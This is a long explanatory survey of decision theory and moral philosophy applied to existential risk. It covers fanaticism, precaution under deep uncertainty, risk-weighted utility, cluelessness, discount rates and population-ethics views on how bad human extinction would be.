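A permissivist is free to have no preference between the gamble she gives up in each trade and the one she gets. To avoid ending up worse off, she can treat her past choices as commitments. After 999,999 trades, she has ranked her current gamble at least as high as her first. She knows the last trade would leave her with a worse gamble than her first, so she refuses it.

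Permissivism requires giving up the assumption that people can compare any two gambles, which the case for maximising expected utility relied on. It also gives less guidance, because it often allows someone either to accept or to turn down a tiny chance of an enormous outcome. But it doesn't require giving in to the mugger, and it avoids the circle of trades. It seems the most defensible position for anyone who cannot accept fanaticism.

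### Does existential risk depend on fanaticism?

Critics sometimes treat work on existential risk as a kind of Pascal's mugging. According to a *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the main moral priority. But a tiny total risk, such as the RHIC accelerator's risk of under two in a billion a year, differs from a sizeable risk that one person can change only slightly. The forecasting tournament's median estimates of extinction risk, 1% and 6%, are sizeable, though a single donor might lower the risk by only one in ten billion.

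Tarsney compares this donor to a voter. One vote changes a candidate's chance of winning very slightly and is very unlikely to decide the election, but the candidate usually has a realistic chance of either winning or losing. Tarsney thinks people should care about how well things turn out, rather than how much difference they themselves make.

The rules above treat the two situations differently:

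| Rule | Total risk of two in a billion | One in ten billion cut in a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | Full weight | Full weight |
| Ignoring cases too unlikely to matter | No weight | No weight if the donor considers only the cases in which the donation is decisive |
| Tail discounting with a 0.01% threshold | No weight except to break ties | Full weight |
| Limited utility | Some weight, but the loss has a limit | Some weight, sometimes more than without a limit |
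| Permissivism | Often optional | Often optional, until earlier choices settle it |

Limited utility can increase the weight given to extinction risk because it makes ordinary improvements to a good future less valuable. Suppose utility again follows the formula u(x) = x / (x + 1,000), and the world will be worth a million units if humanity survives and a thousand if it does not. The chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000. Without a limit on utility, giving up a sure gain of ten units is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by at least about 1 in 100,000. With the limit, a reduction of about 1 in 2 million is enough.

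The argument that small risks add up is most relevant to donors. If ten million people each lower the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, together they lower it by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight million lives in expectation. A government that could achieve the same reduction with one programme could justify it without fanaticism and without counting anyone not yet born.

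Fanaticism matters more when only a vast future could justify the effort. Kowalczyk cites Bostrom's suggestion that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one per cent might be a hundred times as important as saving a million people. A cut of a millionth of a percentage point would save 80 lives in expectation if we count only people now alive, so the rest of the value comes from future generations.

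Even a fanatic has reason to doubt calculations that depend on such small changes. In one of Kowalczyk's examples, a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. Suppose the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion. The true chance could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 in 100 quadrillion, so the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. The donor cannot tell whether donating is better than saving one person for certain.

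## What should guide a decision when probabilities are missing or caution seems right?

Most of the rules in the last section start from known probabilities. For many catastrophes nobody has them, and the best rule may depend on how much people do know. Stefánsson distinguishes four levels of knowledge:

- *Known probabilities.* Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact well enough to treat it as an objective chance.
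- *Comparative probabilities.* Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of a climate catastrophe at 10% or more. It is therefore at least as likely as drawing the only yellow ball from an urn of ten, though nobody has an exact figure.
- *Bare awareness.* People know that something could happen but not how likely it is compared with anything else. Stefánsson puts human extinction caused by AI here, because he thinks experts who give figures would readily accept that they are guessing.
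- *Unawareness.* Nobody has thought of the possible catastrophe.

Expected utility theory fits the asteroid. The other cases involve deep uncertainty, in which the evidence does not justify any single set of probabilities.

### Maximin and its relatives

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of a climate catastrophe between 10% and 20%, and a government can choose among three policies. Carrying on as before costs nothing, but a catastrophe would then cost 100 units. Adaptation, such as building sea walls, costs 8 units and halves the damage. Prevention costs 25 units and removes the danger.

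| Policy | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | −100 | −10 | −20 |
| Adapt | −8 | −58 | −13 | −18 |
| Prevent | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |

Three cautious rules recommend three different policies:

- *Maximin* compares only the worst outcomes, so it recommends prevention (−25).
- *Maxmin expected utility* takes each policy's lowest expected value across the range of probabilities and recommends the policy for which this is highest. That is adaptation (−18).
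- An *optimism-weighted* rule averages each policy's highest and lowest expected values. With equal weights, carrying on scores −15, adaptation −15.5 and prevention −25, so it recommends carrying on. If the government gives the higher value less than 40% of the weight, it recommends adaptation.

Maximin would recommend giving up any amount below 58 units for prevention, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Maxmin expected utility makes some use of the probabilities, but it is very sensitive to the highest one in the range. If one new study raised that figure from 20% to 35%, the rule would switch to prevention, however many other studies supported lower figures.

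When we know only that a catastrophe is possible, we have no range of probabilities to work with, and only maximin still applies. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* names AI as a possible case of this kind and describes maximin as tempting in such situations. But if experts' estimates of the danger from AI are even slightly informative, maximin ignores that information.

Even maximin needs a list of possible outcomes, so it cannot deal with unawareness. Someone who suspects her list is incomplete is in a state of "conscious unawareness", and Stefánsson finds no consensus on how she should choose. Engineers use practical safeguards that also give some protection against accidents nobody has foreseen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they commonly build bridges to carry two or three times the heaviest load they expect, replace flammable materials instead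 of relying on fire extinguishers, and install several independent safety barriers.

### The value of waiting

The government could also wait for better evidence. Suppose free research will reveal whether the catastrophe is coming, and prevention will still cost 25 units at that point. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 25 = 5 units, compared with 18 for adapting now. But the answer might come too late. If the chance of that is q, the expected cost of waiting is

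0.2 × [(1 − q) × 25 + q × 100],

which is more than 18 once q is above about 87%. Real research costs money and rarely gives a definite answer, and prevention may become more expensive in the meantime, so the true limit is lower. With climate change, carbon dioxide also builds up while people wait.

Stefánsson argues that waiting can be a decision to put off defining the options until more is known, which is different from just carrying on.

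If waiting is too costly, the government can act now and pay extra for a choice that is easier to change later. Suppose an ordinary sea wall costs 10 units now and another 20 to replace if the sea rises more than expected. A wall with wider foundations costs 12 now and only another 5 to raise later. The wider foundations have a lower expected cost if the chance of needing a higher wall is above about 13%, and they also cut the largest possible total cost from 30 units to 17. Extinction is the extreme case of lost flexibility, because nobody would be left to change course.

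### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties call for precaution against uncertain dangers. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which countries facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the strong form, as Buchak (2019) puts it in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it.

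The weak form is easy to defend. Scientists mainly guard against false alarms, so they demand strong evidence before they accept that a danger exists. Policymakers also have to worry about missing a real danger. If an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off and discover the defect in the air.

The strong form has a problem when precautions are themselves dangerous. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so trying to be cautious about all of them would forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent extreme warming, or it might disrupt the rainfall that billions of people depend on, so the strong form seems both to require the spraying and to forbid it.

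Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent. The case of the two drugs counts only against a rule that ignores ordinary benefits, so a defender could reply that benefits should at least break ties. But Peterson also assumes that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe would exactly make up for a smaller chance of a cure. The less effective drug could then be made just safe enough to be as good as the other, yet the precautionary rule would still rank it as strictly better because it is safer.

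Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, objects that this assumption fails if the two kinds of harm and benefit cannot be compared so exactly. He also thinks Peterson treats uncertainty too narrowly and misstates the principle. Stewart's later proof allows for incomparable values and probabilities, so the best remaining defence is that supporters of precaution need not accept such a rigid rule.

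In 2006, Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited version, which uses maximin only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats must also be realistic. According to Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this condition. In the climate example, Gardiner's version would not require prevention, because the government has rough probabilities and cares about saving 25 units. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* objects that several practices in navigation fit our intuitions about precaution better than his single rule does.

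Daniel Steel's 2014 version deals more directly with dangerous precautions. He requires a precaution to be *consistent*, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it. He also requires it to be *efficient*, meaning that officials should prefer the cheapest consistent option. If weak evidence is enough to justify spraying particles, equally weak evidence of disrupted rainfall is enough to forbid it. Officials must then demand stronger evidence on both sides or find another measure, such as cutting emissions. These requirements avoid paralysis in many cases but help little when every option carries an equally well-supported risk of catastrophe.

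### Giving more weight to worse outcomes

People can have two different reasons for focusing on the worst case, which *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls "ambiguity aversion" and "risk avoidance". Ambiguity aversion means assuming the worst about unknown probabilities, as in maxmin expected utility. Risk avoidance means caring more about bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known, which Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for.

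For a gamble with a probability p of a good outcome worth b, and otherwise a bad outcome worth w, her formula is

REU = w + r(p) × (b − w).

The gamble's value is w plus the improvement from w to b multiplied by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the improvement gets a weight of a quarter. With more than two outcomes, each outcome's improvement over the next one down gets a weight found by applying r to the chance of doing at least that well.

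The theory can explain the choices that Maurice Allais found. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount in millions of dollars, and r(p) = p². The certain million is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.99, so people choose the certain million. In the other problem, a 10% chance of $5 million is worth about 0.022 and an 11% chance of $1 million about 0.012, so they choose the chance of $5 million.

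Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, but that maximin is not, because it gives no weight to the chance of anything better than the worst outcome. When we choose for other people and do not know their attitudes, she argues, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a carpool driver needs her passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but she does not need it to fix the belts and arrive late. Buchak suggests that the most cautious reasonable attitude is close to giving the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half.

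She applies this to people who will live with the effects of climate policy. In her example, unrestricted industry has a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 to future people and a 95% chance of one worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of the disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the other outcome from 500 to 0.

| Policy | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
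| Unrestricted industry | −25 | −524 |
| Limited emissions | −100 | −199 |

Expected utility favours unrestricted industry, while Buchak's risk-weighted theory favours limiting emissions. Her theory often agrees with the strong precautionary principle, but it also counts the cost of precautions and needs no threshold for "serious" harm. It satisfies Peterson's conditions as long as r always rises with p. Someone who follows it can accept a slightly higher chance of disaster if the benefits are large enough.

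### Could caution favour extinction?

The same theory has a surprising consequence for the survival of humanity. Suppose the future has a 0.6 chance of being worth +100 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 60 − 40 = +20. If r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −100 + 72 = −28,

so extinction looks better. Survival looks better only if the chance of a good future is above about 71%.

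In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) gets a similar result while assuming that a good future is far more likely than a miserable one. His model assigns a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a billion years of happiness, 1 in 10 million to a billion years of misery that would be as bad as the happiness would be good, and 1% to extinction within a century. The remaining probability goes to futures of much smaller value. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds the equivalent of about a billion very happy years of life in expectation.

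Pettigrew then uses r(p) = p^1.5, which is only moderately cautious. Someone with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as much as seeing 35 for certain. The function lowers the happy future's weight to about 1 in 32 million and raises the miserable future's weight to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the theory favours raising the chance of extinction.

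This conclusion applies to people who are cautious. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that we should consider the risk attitudes of the people we affect and give extra weight to the cautious ones. He imagines a group of eight climbers roped together, whose leader must choose between descending safely and continuing towards the summit at the risk of serious injury to everyone. Five would continue and three would descend, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should descend. Future populations will probably include many cautious people too. He does not recommend working for extinction, and leaves open whether the argument is a reason to reject one of its premises.

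The result depends partly on what makes a future good. If art, science and other achievements have value beyond the pleasure they bring, the good in the happy future may exceed the bad in the miserable one. With an exponent of 1.5, the conclusion reverses if these achievements make the happy future between two and three times as valuable. With an exponent of 1.6, it doesn't reverse even if they make the happy future eight times as valuable.

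The best practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future than extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest working directly against threats such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given cut in the chance of misery is better if it makes a good future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. In the example above, raising the chance of a good future from 60% to 75% would raise the risk-weighted value of survival from −28 to +12.5. They add that people are very unlikely to choose extinction, so attempts to bring it about could make a miserable future more likely.

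They also question why other people's risk attitudes should matter. The climbing leader may have a duty to descend simply because she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. Future people raise another difficulty because our choices affect who will exist and what attitudes they will have. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will be cautious but has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will love risk but is certain to have a merely satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice.

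Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a problem in how Pettigrew combines people's interests. Suppose two people each have a welfare of 5 and could instead toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk function r(p) = p², so the toss is worth only ¼ × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse it. But the toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11, so a rule that applies the risk function to total welfare recommends it.

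Pettigrew applies the function to total welfare. In reply to a similar objection, he says that any plausible theory concerned with total welfare must choose the option that is certain to increase it. Mogensen accepts this, but denies that such a rule respects people's attitudes to risk. Assessing the gamble separately for each person would respect them, but he argues that this method fails for people who might never exist, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. This is a strong objection to extending the argument to everyone. It does not affect someone who applies her own cautious attitude to total welfare, and for her the practical reply matters more.

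### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that people know something about the long-run effects of their actions. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely clueless about these effects. As the example of helping a stranger across the road showed, even a small delay can affect the world for centuries. Greaves adds in *Cluelessness* that such effects probably do not cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, so for a million effects it is around a thousand.

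Greaves denies that this makes all decisions impossible. Helping the stranger is as likely to lead to a tyranny as refusing, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in *expected* value even though the actual effects do not.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal probabilities if the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory answers. For example, the chance that an unseen book is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much smaller if each colour counts as a separate possibility. Greaves replies that a restricted version must still be right in clear cases, such as the toss of an unfamiliar coin.

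Greaves identifies a harder problem, "complex cluelessness", where there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Bed nets prevent children from dying of malaria, but saving children also affects population size, which could be good or bad for later generations. The arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* denies that Greaves can separate the simple cases from the complex ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than she thinks.

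One way to represent complex cluelessness is to use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the direct benefits of a donation for bed nets are worth 5 units. On one reasonable set of probabilities, the effects on population add 20 units, and on another they subtract 20. Compared with keeping the money, donating is worth +25 or −15. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every set of probabilities. It permits both donating and keeping the money.
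- A restrictive rule permits an option only if no alternative is better on any set. It permits neither.
- A "supervaluational" rule says that it is indeterminate which option is permitted.

Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. They also differ from ordinary ties, where adding one unit to the donation would make donating the better option. Here it only changes the two values to +26 and −14, one still positive and the other negative.

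Maxmin expected utility doesn't help much either, because its result depends on which option we use as the baseline. Donating has a worst value of −15 relative to keeping the money, so the rule requires keeping it. But keeping the money has a worst value of −25 relative to donating, so with that baseline the rule requires donating. Comparing the total value of the world under each option would avoid this conflict, but nobody can calculate those totals.

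In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen argued that the liberal rule might not rank a charity that prevents malaria above one that grants wishes to sick children, because their long-run effects are so uncertain. The rule can also fail to rank survival above extinction. If the evidence only narrows the chance of a good future to between 40% and 60%, the expected value of survival in the earlier example is anywhere from −20 to +20, and the rule permits choosing either one.

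One response to missing probabilities is to choose a single best estimate anyway. People do something like this when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and Greaves notes that few of them are paralysed by the unknown consequences. Using a single estimate makes a decision possible, but the decision may then depend on an estimate that the evidence hardly supports.

A more recent proposal, "bracketing", is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. It would favour bed nets, because their direct benefits are clear. It also leaves a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would kill all eight billion people now alive, but it gives no weight to future generations if we are clueless about whether their lives would be good.

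## How much should future people count?

How much future people should count depends on whether a harm matters less because it happens later, and on whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. These questions are separate, since someone can think that a death in 2300 is just as bad as a death today and also that nobody loses anything if no one is alive in 2300. Economists have mostly argued about the first question, and philosophers about the second.

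### The Ramsey formula

At a discount rate of r, a harm t years away keeps 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of its weight. The usual formula for choosing the rate goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which people's well-being counts for less just because it comes later. The yearly growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The term ηg discounts future consumption because future people will probably be richer and so gain less from each extra dollar, not because they matter less.

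The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics for the British government, used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. A δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2% give 5.5%, close to the rates in Nordhaus's early work.

| Discount rate | Weight of a harm 200 years away | Worth paying now to prevent $1 trillion of damage then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 6.2% | $62 billion |
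| 2% | 1.9% | $19 billion |
| 5.5% | 0.002% | $22 million |

The middle row is the median answer in a survey of 197 experts by Drupp (2015). Although 92% of them could accept some rate between 1% and 3%, that range leaves room for large disagreement, because a harm 200 years away has 50 times as much weight at 1% as at 3%. Only a minority recommended a rate that matched the Ramsey formula.

The formula can mislead when the harm is a catastrophe. If a disaster made consumption shrink by 1% a year, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 2 would give a discount rate of −1.9%, and a dollar would be worth more to the poorer people of the future than to people today. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard framework concerns small changes to consumption and treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. It therefore gives a Bangladeshi farmer in 2200 the same weight as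 someone with the world's average income. The framework also takes population size as given, so no discount rate can settle whether it is bad that people never exist.

### Does later mean less important?

Stern's 0.1% stands for the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct, leaving nobody to benefit from cutting emissions. He did not think that well-being matters less because it is later. The risk adds up to about 9.5% over a century. The yearly rate, which Stern assumed rather than estimated, is 14 times the most cautious upper bound on natural extinction risk inferred from humanity's survival record. Including extinction risk in the discount rate is also awkward when assessing a policy to prevent extinction, because the policy would change the rate itself. In that case it is clearer to set δ to zero and include extinction among the possible outcomes.

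The case against true time preference is strong. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. Someone whose partner has a birthday tomorrow has just as much reason to buy a present today, though the birthday is now a millennium away. Even a very low rate of time preference has extreme effects over long periods. If well-being loses 0.01% of its weight each year, the interests of people today count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. *How to neglect the long term*, by Wilkinson, lists Henry Sidgwick, Ramsey, Derek Parfit and Tyler Cowen among the defenders of impartiality over time.

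One argument for discounting future damage relies on market returns. Money invested at 5.5% turns $22 million into $1 trillion in 200 years, so spending more than $22 million now to prevent $1 trillion of damage then seems wasteful. But the investment helps the victims only if someone keeps the money invested for two centuries and then gives it to them. Market rates also reflect how living people value their own consumption, because people who are not yet born cannot trade.

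Another argument is that impartiality requires too much sacrifice. The economist Partha Dasgupta considered a simple economy in which savings always earn 4% a year. The best share of income to save is then (4% − δ) / (η × 4%), which is 97.5% with Stern's values. Almost nobody thinks people should live on a fortieth of their income for the sake of richer descendants. But raising η to 2 cuts the share to about 49%, and raising it to 3 cuts it to about 33%, so the problem may be that Stern's η gives too little weight to the present generation being poorer.

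The remaining arguments appeal to partiality. Lloyd defends the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save people, and compares it with the special obligations that many philosophers already accept. Mogensen has explored a version based on kinship. People are less closely related to their great-grandchildren than to their grandchildren, and the present generation as a whole may likewise be less closely related to later generations. Riedener replies that people are at least as closely related to their descendants as to a stranger alive today, and that they should care a good deal about strangers. Kinship can therefore justify putting the next generation first, but not giving later generations a weight that shrinks towards zero.

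### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far greater. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger war would kill 80 million more. But the larger war would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born afterwards, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

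Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, similarly notes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity survives. Extinction seems different because nobody outlives the victims. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, whose review of a book on longtermism is discussed in City Journal, does not share Parfit's judgement. He finds it natural to think that killing 99% of humanity would be almost as bad as killing everyone.

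Parfit's judgement also depends on what happens after the smaller war. Suppose that, without a war, eight billion people would be alive at any time over the next million years. If the survivors' descendants restore that number within a thousand years, the smaller war prevents at most 0.1% of future lives. If the population stays at 80 million permanently, the smaller war prevents 99% of future lives, and extinction would prevent only the remaining 1% in addition.

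In *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that preventing extinction is more cost-effective than preventing smaller catastrophes only if the population would partly recover from the smaller ones. They describe in a *Summary thread* about the book how they tested this with three models of fertility. After a disaster that killed people but spared machines and buildings, only the Malthusian model, in which population depends on the resources available per person, clearly implied a recovery. After one that destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the models did. This leaves a gap in the usual argument for prioritising extinction, though over a million years people's habits could change in ways that no model of fertility covers.

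### What extinction would cost on different views

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its main theories differ enormously on extinction, as an invented example shows. Suppose a life that is only just not worth living has a value of 0, and extinction would deprive each of the eight billion people alive today of 40 units of well-being. It would also prevent a trillion future lives, of which 900 billion would be worth 50 units each, 99 billion would be worth 10 each, and one billion would involve so much suffering that they would be worth −100 each.

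| View | What it counts | Extinction in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | The sum of everyone's well-being | A loss of 46.2 trillion units |
| Critical-level view, with a level of 20 | How far each extra life is above or below the level | A loss of 26.2 trillion units |
| Simple person-affecting view | Gains and losses to people who exist whatever happens | A loss of 0.32 trillion units |
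| Person-affecting view with an asymmetry | The same, but creating miserable lives also counts as bad | A loss of 0.22 trillion units |
| Neutrality | Adding a happy life makes the world neither better nor worse | Neither better nor worse than survival |
| Strict suffering-focused view | Extreme suffering, before anything else | An improvement, because it prevents a billion lives of torment |

The asymmetry in the fourth row matches the common belief that people have no duty to have children who would be happy, but do have a duty not to have children who would be miserable. It makes the verdict on extinction sensitive to small changes in the share of future lives that are miserable. If that share were 0.4% instead of 0.1%, the suffering that extinction prevented would outweigh the loss to everyone now alive.

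All of these views have problems. The best known for the total view is what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*. Ten billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units of well-being have a total of one trillion units. A quadrillion people whose lives are each worth 0.01 units, and so barely worth living, have a total of ten trillion, so on the total view their world is better. Some philosophers accept this and argue that people cannot imagine such large numbers, or that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Others take it as proof that the total view is wrong.

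Person-affecting views avoid the conclusion because the people in the larger population would lose nothing by not existing. But they run into the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a country can conserve its resources or use them up, and its choice affects which children are born, so that after two centuries nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. The people alive then will have lives worth 80 if the country conserves, while different people will have lives worth 40 if it does not. The people with lives worth 40 have no reason to complain, since they would never have existed if the country had conserved. On a simple person-affecting view, using up the resources is therefore not worse for anyone in the distant future, which most people find hard to believe. The problem affects nearly all long-term policy. As The Economist explains, a policy often helps create the population it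 affects, so an analyst cannot just compare the same people with and without it.

A person-affecting theorist can answer that future people have a claim to good lives whoever they turn out to be. This answer deals with the case of wasted resources, but it gives no reason to prevent extinction, because extinction would leave no future people to have the claim.

### The trouble with neutrality

Neutrality about extra lives seems modest, and it fits the thought that the world needs no more people, however happy they would be. But it is hard to combine with ordinary judgements about people who exist in both outcomes. Suppose that Anna is alive today and Ben might be born later.

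| Option | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Never exists |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 60 | 95 |

Under neutrality, option 2 is neither better nor worse than option 1. The two must be incomparable, because if they were equally good, improving Ben's life would make the world better than option 1, which neutrality also rules out. Suppose also that when two outcomes contain the same people, the one with more total well-being is better. Option 3 is then better than option 2. If option 1 were better than option 3, it would also be better than option 2, which contradicts neutrality. So option 3 is not worse than option 1, even though Anna has lost 40 units and Ben's existence was supposed to make no difference.

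Broome called this "greedy" neutrality, because the supposedly neutral addition cancels out a real loss. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality About Creating Good Lives*, uses it against people who hope neutrality will protect them from the demands of longtermism. Under neutrality, more future people can never outweigh a terrible decline in the lives of people today, but Steele shows that enough of them can still offset it, so that the decline does not make the world worse. Predictions of future population therefore still matter to decisions that affect people today. She concludes that critics would do better to question longtermists' empirical assumptions. She returned to the subject in her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

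Greedy neutrality can also cancel out gains. Suppose Anna gets 0 if humanity goes extinct, but if it survives, she gets 100 and Ben gets 80. A third outcome, in which Anna gets 0 and Ben gets 190, is better than survival because its total is higher. Under neutrality, this third outcome is not better than extinction, because it only adds Ben. So survival cannot be better than extinction either, even though it saves Anna's life. This seems a worse result for neutrality than the one Steele describes, because almost everyone who finds neutrality attractive still thinks it would be bad if eight billion people died.

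### Critical levels and suffering

A critical-level view avoids incomparability by setting a level of well-being above which an extra life makes the world better and below which it makes the world worse. If the level is 20, adding a quadrillion lives worth 0.01 would make the world much worse, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. But adding lives worth 10 also makes the world worse, even though the people who live them are glad to be alive. Adding a hundred such lives lowers the value of the world by 1,000, while adding one life of torment worth −100 lowers it by only 120, so the view implies that adding the life of torment is better.

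Whether extinction would be bad then depends on where the level is. If every future life would be worth 15, extinction would be an improvement if the level is 20 and a great loss if it is 10. Broome thought there was a single level but did not claim to know where it was, so he could not say whether an early extinction would make the world worse, though he was inclined to think so.

On suffering-focused views, preventing misery takes priority over creating happiness. Knutsson describes a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain. Such views may look eccentric, but Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a strict version follows from premises that many people would accept:

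- Some lives are so terrible that enough of them would be worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living.
- Adding a happy population to the world, however large, makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with it.

The second premise implies that adding any happy population makes the world worse if enough slightly bad lives are added with it. The first implies that some number of terrible lives would be even worse than those slightly bad ones. So adding the happy population together with that many terrible lives also makes the world worse, however large or happy that population is.

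A long human future would almost certainly contain some lives like that, so the conclusion seems to favour extinction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that a ranking of populations is only one part of ethics and can be combined with other principles on which extinction would still be undesirable. It also questions whether extinction is always bad, for instance if everyone freely chose not to have children. Mogensen himself took arguments favouring extinction seriously in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, but concluded that people should remain committed to humanity's survival.

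### Reasons to survive that do not depend on extra lives

Some philosophers think the debate about adding happy lives misses much of what is bad about extinction. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considers a world in which everyone is infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. He expects people in both cases would lose interest in much of what they now value. A scientist might see little point in looking for a cancer cure that will take 50 years, or a novelist in adding to a literature that is about to end.

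If Scheffler is right, living people depend on future generations for the meaning of their own activities, and extinction would harm them even if it cut no life short. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept this reason to prevent extinction. But it is strongest for the next few generations. Few people lose interest in their work when they learn that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, so the argument gives little reason to care about the next billion years.

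Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a species, a language or an artistic tradition can be. People who value a language want it to survive, but they need not want it to have as many speakers as possible. Similarly, the value of humanity can be a reason to prevent extinction without being a reason to create more people. Frick can therefore reject the repugnant conclusion and still agree with Parfit that the death of the last 1% is especially bad. But if the value does not grow with the number of people, it may be too small to outweigh everything else, a point Riedener makes about the flourishing of humanity as a species.

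Kaczmarek and Beard argue that past sacrifices give us a reason to prevent extinction. When someone makes a sacrifice for other people's good, they claim, the beneficiaries acquire a duty to get as much value from it as they can. Earlier generations fought diseases and tyrants partly for the sake of those who came later, and extinction would waste much of what they gave up. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objected that making a sacrifice more worthwhile is not in itself a duty, and that the argument assumes people benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard have replied to both objections, but the second revives the dispute about extra lives that their approach was supposed to avoid.

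### Can the far future create duties?

Even if the far future has enormous value, people may not be obliged to act for its sake. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that they usually are in the most important decisions. They rely on the principle that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are high, meaning that one option could do much more good, choosing it breaks no serious moral rule, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.

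Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, challenges this using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and different people's objections cannot be added together. Saving one person from death therefore comes before curing any number of headaches.

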